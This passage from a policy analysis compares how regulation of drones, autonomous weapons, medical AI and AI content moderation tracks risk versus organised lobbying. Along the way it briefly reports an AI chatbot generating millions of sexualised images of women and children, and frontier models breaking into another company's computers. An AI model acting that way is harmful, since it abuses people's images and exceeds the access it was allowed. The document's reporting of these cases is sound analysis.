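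| Worst plausible case | A missed disease, repeated across many hospitals | A fatal drug error or a mishandled suicidal patient | Delayed treatment for many members of a plan | A fatal delay after false reassurance, repeated across many users |
| People exposed | Patients at many hospitals | Few so far, mostly in pilots | Members of plans that use it | Hundreds of millions |
| Organised opposition | Weak | Strong: doctors and therapists | Strong: doctors, against equally organised insurers | Weak |
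| Rule strength | 3, with growing exemptions | 4 for therapy in Illinois; 3 in Utah's pilots | 4 for refusals in California | 0 |

The rules are not stricter where the measured risk is higher. Legislators wrote the two strictest rules, on therapy and on insurers' refusals, without a good estimate of how often the software does harm. The products with the most users and some of the best-documented errors have the fewest rules. But nobody has comparable injury rates for all four groups, so AI therapy could be the most dangerous.

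Organised opposition predicts the scores better, with two important exceptions. Radiologists mostly welcome image-reading software, but the 1976 law on medical devices still requires prior approval for it. In Utah, the strongest profession in the country could not stop a small company, because the state had already given an agency the power to waive the law.

Illinois law provides the closest thing to a matched comparison. It bars companies from offering residents a chatbot as a therapist, but it does not apply when a resident describes the same symptoms to a general chatbot, which may run on the same model. The general chatbot has many more users, and no therapist supervises it either. The risk is probably similar in both conversations, but only the chatbot offered as a therapist competes openly with a licensed profession.

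## Drones: can a regulator act with little outside pressure?

American aviation law restricted commercial drones before they competed with any trade or profession. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, and its software keeps it steady and can often fly a whole route. Federal law forbids flying aircraft without FAA approval, and the FAA announced in 2007 that this covered drones flown for business. The Phantom, the camera drone that made the hobby popular, went on sale in 2013. Because the restriction was already in place, companies that wanted to sell aerial photographs or deliver parcels had to lobby for permission.

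The policy survived a legal challenge. In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a foam glider around the University of Virginia to film a promotional video, and the FAA proposed a $10,000 fine. A judge dismissed the fine in March 2014 after finding no binding rule on such small aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board overruled the judge that November, ruling that a drone is legally an aircraft.

### The hobbyists' exemption

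Congress first told the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace in 2012, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Drone makers had lobbied for this. The same act treated hobbyists better, barring the FAA from making any new rule about model aircraft flown for fun, as long as their owners followed the safety guidelines of a "nationwide community-based organization".

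That phrase described the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a club founded in 1936 that had lobbied for the exemption. Its selective incentives, in Olson's sense, are liability insurance, a magazine and access to flying fields. The condition in the act also gave hobbyists a new reason to follow the Academy's code. An exemption is also a political favour, and a small organised group won this one while the people under the flight paths hardly noticed.

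Under the act, a person could fly a drone over a field for pleasure but needed federal permission to fly the same drone over the same field for a fee. The hazard was identical, or slightly lower for the paid flight if professionals take more care. Paid drones could take work from helicopter crews and crop-dusting pilots, but the FAA had made this distinction before those trades had anything to fear, and Congress then wrote it into law for the hobbyists' benefit. The difference in rules owed more to old regulatory categories and an organised group of users than to pressure from any threatened trade.

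### Paid flights

From 2014 the FAA allowed companies to fly drones case by case. The first exemptions went to six film production firms with the backing of Hollywood's trade association, and thousands more followed. Most required the operator to hold a conventional pilot's licence.

Part 107, the rule that took effect in August 2016, replaced the licence with a written test. It covered drones under 55 pounds, flown in daylight, below 400 feet, within the operator's sight and away from bystanders. Operators could apply for waivers of most of these limits, and the FAA later relaxed those on night flights and flights over people.

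Crop-dusting pilots, who fly at the same heights as drones, wanted lights and tracking equipment on every drone but instead got the right of way over them. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, complained that the rule left out hobbyists. Delivery firms did worst, because a drone that must stay in sight cannot carry parcels far. They had to qualify as small airlines, and Wing, a sister company of Waymo, was the first to do so, in 2019. The Teamsters raised their worry about jobs with the employer, asking UPS in the 2018 contract talks to rule out drone deliveries.

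The two pilots' groups wanted similar things for different reasons. Crop-duster pilots compete directly with spraying drones. Airline pilots lose no work to small drones, but they would be on board in a collision. Because their union has no income to protect from small drones, it is closer to a policy entrepreneur, although its members bear the risk themselves.

### How the hobbyists lost ground

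In December 2015 the FAA, acting without Congress, required owners to register any drone heavier than 250 grams, including those flown for fun. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued. A federal appeals court ruled for him in May 2017 because the requirement was a new rule on model aircraft, which Congress had forbidden in the Academy's exemption. Congress restored registration that December.

By then most recreational flyers had bought a camera drone in a shop and never joined a club. Airlines, their pilots, air traffic controllers and commercial drone companies all wanted the exemption ended. The drone companies could not plan routes through airspace full of untraceable hobby drones. In 2018 Congress replaced the exemption with a narrower one. Hobbyists now take a free online test, stay below 400 feet and ask permission to fly near busy airports, but they do not need a certificate.

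The FAA next wrote a remote identification rule, finished in January 2021, that requires most drones to broadcast their identity, their position and their operator's location. Police and security agencies pressed for the rule and delayed wider permission to fly over people until they got it. The proposal drew about 53,000 comments, many from hobbyists. The FAA dropped a plan to make drones also report over the internet, and it let clubs apply for fixed sites where older models may fly without broadcasting. A drone-racing retailer challenged the rule in court and lost.

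Rules for paid flying loosened while rules for recreational flying tightened, so the two became more alike. The account that stresses existing law predicted the loosening. The tightening needed a coalition too strong for the Academy to resist, and that coalition included the drone industry.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Inspecting a pipeline or delivering medicine by drone requires flying beyond the operator's sight, and companies have needed individual permission to do this. The FAA approved about 1,200 such waivers in 2020 and nearly 27,000 in 2023. Part 108, which the agency proposed on 7 August 2025, would replace them with standing permits and certificates. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects benefits for emergency response, inspection and logistics if the FAA gets the safety arrangements right.

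The dispute is over who gives way, because the proposal would sometimes require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to drones. These aircraft are mostly older light planes, gliders and balloons. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists the exceptions, which include aircraft using airports or flying in the busier controlled airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

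The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants to keep the present right-of-way order, which is based on which aircraft can manoeuvre better, and to require drones to detect every aircraft whether it broadcasts or not. FAA guidance supports the pilots' case. It says a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away. A light plane and a drone closing at 150 knots cover about 250 feet a second, so the pilot would have to spot the drone from more than 3,000 feet. Few people could see a small delivery drone at that distance. Drone companies answer that sensors able to find every silent aircraft are heavy and expensive, while a broadcasting device in the plane solves the problem for everybody.

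The FAA reopened comments on this point in January 2026, and Congress's audit office then found gaps in its planning for collision avoidance. The final rule has been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July. The agency missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The drone industry's trade body asked for immediate publication that day. The FAA had also published the proposal nearly 11 months late. When a product is banned until a regulator permits it, the regulator can keep it off the market by being slow, and here the deadlines in the statute did not hurry the agency much.

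### What drones have hit

Drones have collided with crewed aircraft. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone, flown out of its owner's sight, struck an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island and dented a rotor blade. Three weeks later another hit a small passenger plane approaching Quebec City. In January 2025 a drone punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles fires, grounding it for days. All three aircraft landed safely.

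People on the ground get hurt more often. University of Florida researchers estimated from hospital samples that American emergency departments treated about 4,250 drone injuries between 2015 and 2020, roughly 700 a year. The typical injury is a propeller cut, but some are much worse. In December 2024 a drone from a holiday light show in Orlando hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. Model aircraft, the subject of the exemption, can also be dangerous. In 2013 a remote-controlled helicopter killed its 19-year-old operator in a Brooklyn park.

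In 2017, universities working for the FAA simulated drone impacts on airliners and business jets. They concluded that a drone does more structural damage than a bird of the same weight, because its motors, battery and camera are hard. In 2018 the University of Dayton fired a two-pound drone at the wing of a light aircraft at 238 miles per hour, and it tore through the leading edge and damaged the main spar. DJI, the Chinese company that made the drone, objected that the two aircraft could not collide at that speed in normal flight. Neither experiment provides an estimate of how often collisions will happen. Birds hit American aircraft about 20,000 times a year and seldom bring one down.

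Most public alarm about drones comes from sighting reports, and the FAA receives more than 100 a month from around airports. The Associated Press found that drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of the near misses that passenger plane crews reported at the 30 busiest American airports in 2024.

Pilots' reports of drones are weak evidence. A pilot passing at speed has a second or two to tell a drone from a bird or a balloon, and investigators can rarely check. American controllers handle about 45,000 flights a day. If the crew of one flight in 15,000 mistook a bird or a balloon for a drone, there would be three false reports a day, or 90 a month, even if no drones were flying. The number of near misses also depends on who counts them. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which had a regulatory exemption to defend, reviewed 764 reports from 2014 and 2015 and found that only 27 described a near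 miss. Researchers at Bard College, who judged the distances for themselves, classed 327 of 921 reports from an overlapping period as close encounters.

Unconfirmed sightings can change the law. In December 2018 reports of drones closed Gatwick Airport, near London, for parts of three days and disrupted about 140,000 passengers. Police never found a drone or an operator. Within three months the British government had widened the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometre to about five. The alarm view predicts this kind of response. New Jersey had a similar wave of drone reports in late 2024. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads, and federal agencies attributed the sightings to lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars.

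### Do these rules fit the hazard better?

The limits on civil drones follow risk in one respect, since they get stricter with weight, height, distance from the operator and the number of people underneath, all of which affect how much harm a crash would cause. Neither the law on AI therapy nor Washington's cap on robotaxis is graded in this way.

The 250-gram line even came with a calculation. A task force of manufacturers, retailers, pilots and hobbyists assumed that a drone fails once in 100 flight hours, over a crowded area with 0.0039 people per square metre. Each person presents a target of 0.02 square metres, one in five is out of doors, and a 250-gram drone at full falling speed kills three times in ten:

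0.01 × 0.0039 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00000005 deaths per flight hour

That is about one death per 20 million hours, compared with roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours in private flying. Several inputs were guesses, and the calculation leaves out collisions with aircraft. But anyone who disagrees can replace a number and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with a rule that a profession drafted to protect its title.

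The rules match the risk less well for different types of flyer. The Staten Island and Los Angeles collisions both involved recreational flyers, who face lighter rules. Nobody records how many hours drones fly, so the FAA cannot calculate an accident rate to compare with its restrictions, as Waymo's mileage allows for its cars. Carpenter's theory of reputation would explain why the agency has leaned towards caution anyway, since losing an airliner to a drone would damage its reputation far more than a late delivery of medicine.

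### Chinese-made drones

DJI has long sold most of the drones in America. The US Army stopped using them in 2017, and Congress later barred federal agencies from buying Chinese models. At the end of 2024 Congress gave the security agencies a year to review DJI. If none completed a review, the Federal Communications Commission would have to stop approving the company's new models. No agency did. On 22 December 2025 the commission went further and put all new foreign-made drones on its restricted list, with exemptions for those that defence or homeland security officials clear. Existing models remain legal to sell and fly.

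Officials fear that China could collect pictures of bridges and power stations, or disable drones that emergency services rely on. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, but there is little public evidence that either has happened. In 2020 researchers found that DJI's Android app could install software without going through Google's store, while an audit of three DJI models by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found no data going to China.

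American manufacturers such as Skydio lobbied for the limits and gain from them, which fits Yandle's account of regulation. Many police departments and farmers objected, because they buy DJI drones, which are cheaper and often work better. The 2025 decision covers makers in allied countries and leaves Chinese drones already in use alone, and both features look more like protection from competition than defence against spying. Supporters reply that a country unable to build its own drones would be helpless in a war like Ukraine's. That is a fair argument, but acting on it requires helping domestic makers, so if that is the purpose, nobody can separate the security motive from the commercial one by looking at the rule.

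### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon, often an armed drone, selects a target and attacks it without further human intervention. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, such weapons are already in use and spreading. Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) are more cautious, saying there have been a few deployments in conflict zones but no wide rollout so far.

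No civilian trade loses income to these weapons, so the opposition view predicts few limits. Pressure for limits comes from the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general, Pope Leo XIV, the Stop Killer Robots coalition and a group of mostly small and middle-sized states. They argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and that nobody could properly be held responsible for its mistakes. Their support in United Nations votes makes them look strong.

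| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024, committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025, General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

The first row comes from United Nations records. For the second row, Human Rights Watch (2024) adds that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained in the final vote, including Russia, China, India and Israel, were investing heavily in military AI. In 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States joined Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea in voting no. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records the support for the 2026 resolution. None of these resolutions is binding.

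A binding rule was supposed to come through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed opening treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

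The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing laws of war are enough. Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether it binds them. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the talks defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

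The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Even if each of the 128 members had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of no objection would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. The states that objected in Geneva also build the weapons, so the suppliers' strength, *P* in the rough model, amounted to a veto.

Campaigners have won bans without consensus before. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster bombs left the consensus process and signed their own treaties in 1997 and 2008, though no displaced trade had pressed for them. Russia, China and the United States stayed out of both. Such treaties can also weaken later, and by the time of the 2025 Assembly votes, several countries reportedly intended to leave the landmine convention.

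### Scoring the three cases

| | Civil drones | Chinese-made drones | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm | Few confirmed collisions; about 700 emergency visits a year in 2015–2020; no rate per hour | No public count of spying or sabotage | Unknown |
| Worst plausible case | An airliner lost | Emergency services' drones disabled in a crisis | Mass killing of civilians |
| People exposed | Air passengers and people under flight paths | People near sensitive sites and users of the drones | Anyone in a war zone |
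| Organised opposition | Moderate: crop-dusters over income, other pilots over their own safety | Strong: American makers, against many users | None from a displaced trade |
| Rule strength | 3 for paid flights, about 2 for hobbyists | 4 for new models, with exemptions | 0 internationally, beyond the general laws of war |

The weapons can kill by far the most people and have the weakest specific rules. That fits the view that rules depend on organized opposition, but the supplier's veto would keep the rules weak even if soldiers had a union that fought to keep the work. The limits on Chinese drones score highest, though they have the least public evidence of harm behind them. They are also the only case in which a domestic industry profits directly from the rule.

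## Content moderation: which online harms get rules?

On social media, AI is mostly a safety measure, whereas self-driving cars and drones are products that can hurt people. Platforms use software to decide which posts, images and videos stay up, and the hazard is that it removes too little or too much. Film studios and record companies lose income when a filter misses a pirated copy, but few people do when it misses a harassing message. Opposition here therefore means pressure on platforms from an organised group that loses money from what the platforms leave up. If such pressure decides the rules, we should expect stricter ones for copyright than for harassment, self-harm material or fraud.

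### How software decides what to remove

A matching system turns known images and recordings into strings of characters, called hashes or fingerprints, and checks each new upload against a database of them, so it finds only copies of material that somebody has already identified. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule, and the platform removes posts that score above a threshold.

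The threshold at which a classifier removes a post matters because most posts are harmless. Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million posts, it removes 950 bad ones and 9,990 lawful ones. The platform can truthfully report that it catches 95 per cent of bad posts, although more than nine in ten of its removals are mistakes. A higher threshold would remove fewer lawful posts but miss more bad ones. If the law penalises platforms only for what they leave up, they have reason to remove too much.

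Companies publish little that would show how much harmful content they leave up or how many of their removals are wrong. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them through automated detection. Those figures count removals, so they don't measure either kind of error.

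### Copyright, where the victims are organised

The American rules on online copying came out of a bargain that studios and record companies struck with telephone and internet companies. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an online service does not pay damages for its users' copying if it follows the notice-and-takedown procedure. The copyright owner sends a notice identifying the copy, and the service promptly removes it and tells the uploader. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the service restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. The service must also close the accounts of repeat offenders. Courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, so a service that ignored notices about 1,000 films could owe $150 million.

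Copyright owners soon got more than the law required. In 2007 Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount, sued YouTube for $1 billion, and YouTube launched Content ID the same year. Owners supply reference copies, software compares every new video with them, and each owner decides in advance whether a match blocks the video or sends its advertising revenue to the owner. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that only 4,454 owners used the system that year, and that they made 99.48 per cent of all copyright claims and removals on the site, about 560,000 each on average. In more than 90 per cent of cases they took the advertising money and left the video up. By the end of 2024 owners had received more than $12 billion this way.

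Uploaders disputed 0.51 per cent of the 2025 claims and won 67 per cent of those disputes, so they overturned about one claim in 290. The share of claims that were wrong may differ, since some uploaders win only because the owner never replies, as Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains, and others never dispute a wrong claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that creators are afraid of losing their channels if they do (EFF). If only one wrongly accused uploader in 20 filed a dispute, and every winning dispute reflected a real mistake, about 7 per cent of claims would be wrong, or some 170 million a year.

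For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos. They contrast its advanced technology with the institutional arrangements around it. The software can recognise a recording perfectly and still enforce an invalid claim, because it relies on claimants to say what they own. In 2018 an Australian musician received five copyright claims on ten hours of white noise he had generated himself.

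The EU went further with Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive, which makes large video- and music-sharing sites liable for their users' uploads unless they have made their best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified. In practice that means filters like Content ID. Google campaigned against the article, more than 5 million people signed a petition against it, and tens of thousands marched in Germany. The European Parliament still passed the directive, by 348 votes to 274, so organised copyright owners got their rule despite opposition from a rich company and many members of the public.

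Copyright owners sometimes lose. In January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English site for a day to protest the Stop Online Piracy Act, an American bill that would have let owners seek orders cutting off foreign pirate sites. The shutdown showed millions of people what they might lose under the bill, and Congress dropped it.

### What Section 230 shields

Harassment, self-harm material and fraud hurt people who have no trade association. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of its users' posts and protects a site that removes material in good faith. A site therefore faces little legal risk whether it removes too much or too little.

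Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick complained repeatedly, then sued Grindr, and in 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred the case. Section 230 would not have barred a studio's copyright claim, because the 1996 statute has always exempted intellectual property law from its protections for platforms, along with federal criminal law and communications privacy law.

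Congress has since added one exception to Section 230. In 2018 it removed websites' immunity from some trafficking claims, after courts had protected Backpage, a classified-advertising site used by sex traffickers. Survivors and their families campaigned for the change. The internet companies' trade association opposed the bill at first, then endorsed an amended version. The FBI closed Backpage under older laws days before the president signed the bill. Congress's audit office found that by 2021 federal prosecutors had used the offence created by the new law once.

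Courts have also let some people sue over a product's design instead of its users' posts, as in a 2021 ruling on a Snapchat filter that showed how fast the user was driving.

Fraud victims are scattered too, but in Britain an organised industry took on some of their losses. In 2019 British banks agreed to refund many customers whom criminals had tricked into sending money. The banks then joined consumer groups in demanding that the government make platforms act on scam advertisements, and ministers added such a duty to the Online Safety Bill in 2022. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published a draft code for the duty in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. The United States has no comparable law requiring platforms to check advertisements for scams, although Americans reported losing $1.9 billion in 2024 to frauds that began on social media.

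### Sexual deepfakes in the United States

In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright infringements and half as nude images shared without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks. The content was the same in both groups, but only copyright law gave X a reason to act quickly.

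Much of the pressure to change this came from teenagers. Classmates had made fake nudes of Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey, and both girls and their mothers lobbied Congress. Snapchat removed the images of Berry only after Senator Ted Cruz's office called the company. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, co-sponsored it. Melania Trump took up the cause in 2025. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House passed it 409 to 2.

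The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Platforms must also remove a reported image, and known copies, within 48 hours. The criminal part took effect when the president signed the law on 19 May 2025, and the platforms' duties began a year later, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*.

Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap supported the bill. They had little to lose, since they already banned such images and the bill gave victims no right to sue them. The heaviest burden falls on small firms that sell "nudify" tools, which digitally undress people in photographs. These firms had no lobby and could hardly defend themselves in public.

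The Kids Online Safety Act, which threatened the big platforms, did worse. It would have required them to take reasonable care that their design did not contribute to harms such as suicidal behaviour and eating disorders. Bereaved parents campaigned for it and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but Meta and the industry's trade groups opposed it, and the House did not vote on it that session. Civil-liberties groups opposed both bills, and the children's bill also faced opposition from people who feared it would hide material for gay and transgender teenagers. So company power may not be the whole explanation, but the two results match what Callander would expect when suppliers differ in strength.

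The FTC, the consumer-protection agency that enforces the platforms' duties, promptly opened a website for complaints (FTC 2026). It had already sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then wrote to 12 nudify companies that appeared to have no process for removal requests, warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC 2026).

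### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union banned AI "nudifier" apps. Around the start of 2026, users of X had Elon Musk's chatbot Grok undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage that followed.

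Legislators added the ban to a bill that was already under way, the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone parts of the EU's AI Act. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that the Parliament had "fought for the ban". Legislators agreed on the text in May, and the law took effect in July. It also gave industry up to 16 more months to meet other requirements (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock*, 2026), so companies that wanted the delay had a reason not to hold up the bill.

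The EU ban covers AI systems sold for making child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against such use, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The safeguards provision covers general image generators like Grok. Fines for banned uses of AI can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban began to apply only on 2 December 2026, so there is no enforcement record yet.

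### Britain's Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a London schoolgirl, died in 2017 at 14. In her last six months she saved, shared or liked about 2,100 Instagram posts related to suicide, self-harm or depression, and in 2022 a coroner found that such material contributed to her death. Her father, Ian, became the best-known campaigner for the Online Safety Act, alongside children's charities and other bereaved families. The Act became law in October 2023.

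Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children, and to take proportionate steps against them. It also requires strong age checks for pornography. Bereaved families helped get the law passed, while groups with more specific interests shaped its exceptions. Large platforms said they accepted regulation in principle but fought particular clauses. WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave Britain over a power to make them scan encrypted messages. Companies that sell age checks stood to profit from the law, and newspapers won an exemption for their journalism. Ministers dropped a duty covering lawful material that might harm adults after free-speech objections.

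Ofcom has enforced the act most visibly against small sites. It had investigated nearly 100 services by May 2026. It fined an operator of pornography sites £1.35 million, according to *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement with new fines* (Antoniou, 2026). It also fined a suicide forum £950,000. Reports have linked the forum to more than 130 British deaths. The forum then blocked British visitors, and although a few can still get in, Ofcom decided not to ask a court to block the site. Age checks have spread further. Of the 100 most popular pornography services, 77 had checks and 7 more had shut out British users, according to Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin March 2026* (2026).

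Large platforms are harder to supervise. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that a court rejected the companies' challenge to requests for information about their moderation. Ofcom also opened an investigation into X after the Grok scandal. But according to Reed Smith, Ofcom reported in October 2026 that there had been no significant change in how many children saw harmful content in the nine months after the children's duties began. That suggests the act has so far worked better at keeping children off particular sites than at changing what the biggest platforms show them. The pattern resembles what Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin found in older British regimes, where public opinion set a strict standard and enforcement fell short of it.

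### The moderators AI is replacing

Content moderation does have workers who could lose their jobs to AI. Moderators watch the videos that software cannot judge, including killings and child abuse. In June 2026 Meta said AI did half of its content review, and it planned to raise the share to 90 per cent by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). In July TikTok announced 667 job cuts in Ireland, 40 per cent of its staff there, after earlier cuts in London, Germany and the Netherlands (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*).

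The moderators organised, with modest results:

- In Berlin, about 150 TikTok moderators faced replacement by AI or outside contractors. Their union, ver.di, held strikes in July and September 2025. The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025) gives the demands, which were three years' salary as severance and 12 months' extra notice. The union said that management refused to negotiate.
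- In Barcelona, a contractor that moderated Facebook and Instagram laid off about 2,060 people in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. The main unions negotiated a redundancy package, and 96 per cent of staff approved it in an online vote, according to Eurofound (2025). A smaller union later sued to have the workers rehired, as The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports.
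- In London, around 400 TikTok moderators lost their jobs. The company began the redundancies a week before a vote on union recognition, and some of the workers filed a tribunal claim, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026). TikTok denies that it was trying to stop the union.

The London workers also found allies of the kind Yandle described. *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok* reports that British union leaders and online-safety campaigners wrote jointly to the chair of a parliamentary committee, arguing that the cuts would sacrifice users' safety. None of these disputes produced a rule requiring human moderators.

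Moderators have much less leverage than taxi drivers, although both are defending a livelihood against software. A robotaxi has to operate in the city where the drivers vote, while a company can moderate German videos from another country. Platforms also need no permit to change how they moderate, so a union has no application to block. Some of the Berlin workers could have lost the right to live in Germany along with their jobs, and residents on work visas cannot vote in German elections.

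The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires larger platforms to involve people in deciding users' complaints about removals. That rule was written to protect users, several years before these layoffs.

The moderators may still be right about safety. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the company's AI misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave. Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more violations. Both claims could be true. If nine-tenths of human moderators' mistakes were in English, and AI made 20 per cent fewer mistakes in English but 50 per cent more in every other language, the total would still fall by 13 per cent. Publishing error rates by language would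 show whether something like this is happening.

### Do these laws remove lawful speech?

Civil-liberties groups object that if a law punishes a platform for leaving material up but never for taking it down, the platform will delete lawful speech to be safe. The Take It Down Act has this design, since it protects platforms that remove images in good faith and lacks the counter-notice that the 1998 copyright law gives uploaders. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned against image abuse for years, supported making it a crime but warned that people would misuse the removal process. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online.

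Older laws provide evidence for the objection. Two days after the Senate passed the 2018 trafficking exception, Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, most of which was lawful. TorrentFreak reports that YouTube judged more than 6 per cent of the removal requests sent through its public copyright form in 2025 to be probable false claims of ownership. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, interviewed social media creators about copyright filtering and found that most censored or adjusted their own work before posting it. In Britain, a forum for hamster owners shut down in 2025 because its volunteers could not manage the Online Safety Act's paperwork.

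Supporters can reply that sexual images are easier to judge than copyright. A moderator can see at once that a reported cartoon of a politician is not a nude, but can't tell who owns a recording by listening to it. Supporters can also argue that leaving up a genuine deepfake does more harm than wrongly removing a lawful picture. If it were 20 times as bad, removing every reported image without checking would do less harm than leaving them all up, as long as more than one request in 21 was genuine.

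That calculation is weaker for adult performers and political targets. Performers publish lawful sexual images, and a moderator cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication. Political targets may face organised campaigns of false reports. Allowing counter-notices, which contest a removal, and penalising people who lie in reports would protect both groups with little harm to victims, so the objection supports amending the American law rather than repealing it.

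### Copyright, deepfakes and self-harm material compared

Copyright law protects income and so is not a safety rule, but its strength can go on the same scale for comparison.

| | Copyright | Sexual deepfakes | Self-harm material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm | 2.5 billion Content ID claims a year, with an unknown share mistaken | Unknown; one estimate of 3 million Grok images in 11 days | Unknown |
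| Worst plausible case | Large loss of income | Suicide of a victim; lasting abuse | Suicides of many users |
| People exposed | Owners of films, music and other works | Anyone with a photograph online, mostly women and girls | Hundreds of millions of users, including children |
| Organised opposition | Strong: studios, record companies, publishers | None from a trade; victims and politicians | None from a trade; bereaved families and charities |
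| Rule strength | 2 in the US and EU, with filtering in the EU | 2 for American platforms; 4 for tools in the EU | 2 in Britain; 0 federally in the US |

American law on copyright and self-harm material fits the opposition view closely, because the rules on self-harm material are weaker even though it can kill. Deepfakes do not fit, because their victims won a ban in Europe and a removal duty in America without the support of any trade. It helped that the suppliers were either small or, in Grok's case, in the middle of a scandal.

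Organised victims, such as film studios, still have better tools for detecting uploads that harm them. YouTube built a matching system for copyright owners in 2007 and now checks every upload against studios' reference copies, while a woman whose face is in a deepfake usually has to find each image herself before she can report it. Britain has started to narrow that gap. Since 30 September 2026 Ofcom has expected higher-risk services to use hash matching, or something equally effective, to stop known intimate images from being uploaded again. Within a month it had opened investigations into two adult sites over this measure.

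## Chatbots and frontier models: who supplies the pressure when no trade is displaced?

OpenAI makes a chatbot that teenagers confide in and models that have broken into another company's computers. No organised group loses income to either. Therapists fought software sold as therapy, but a companion chatbot does not take work from a licensed profession. Frontier models threaten many office jobs, but most people in those jobs have no union. Both products still face some safety rules, so somebody other than a threatened union, profession or firm must have pressed for them.

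### From two deaths to state laws

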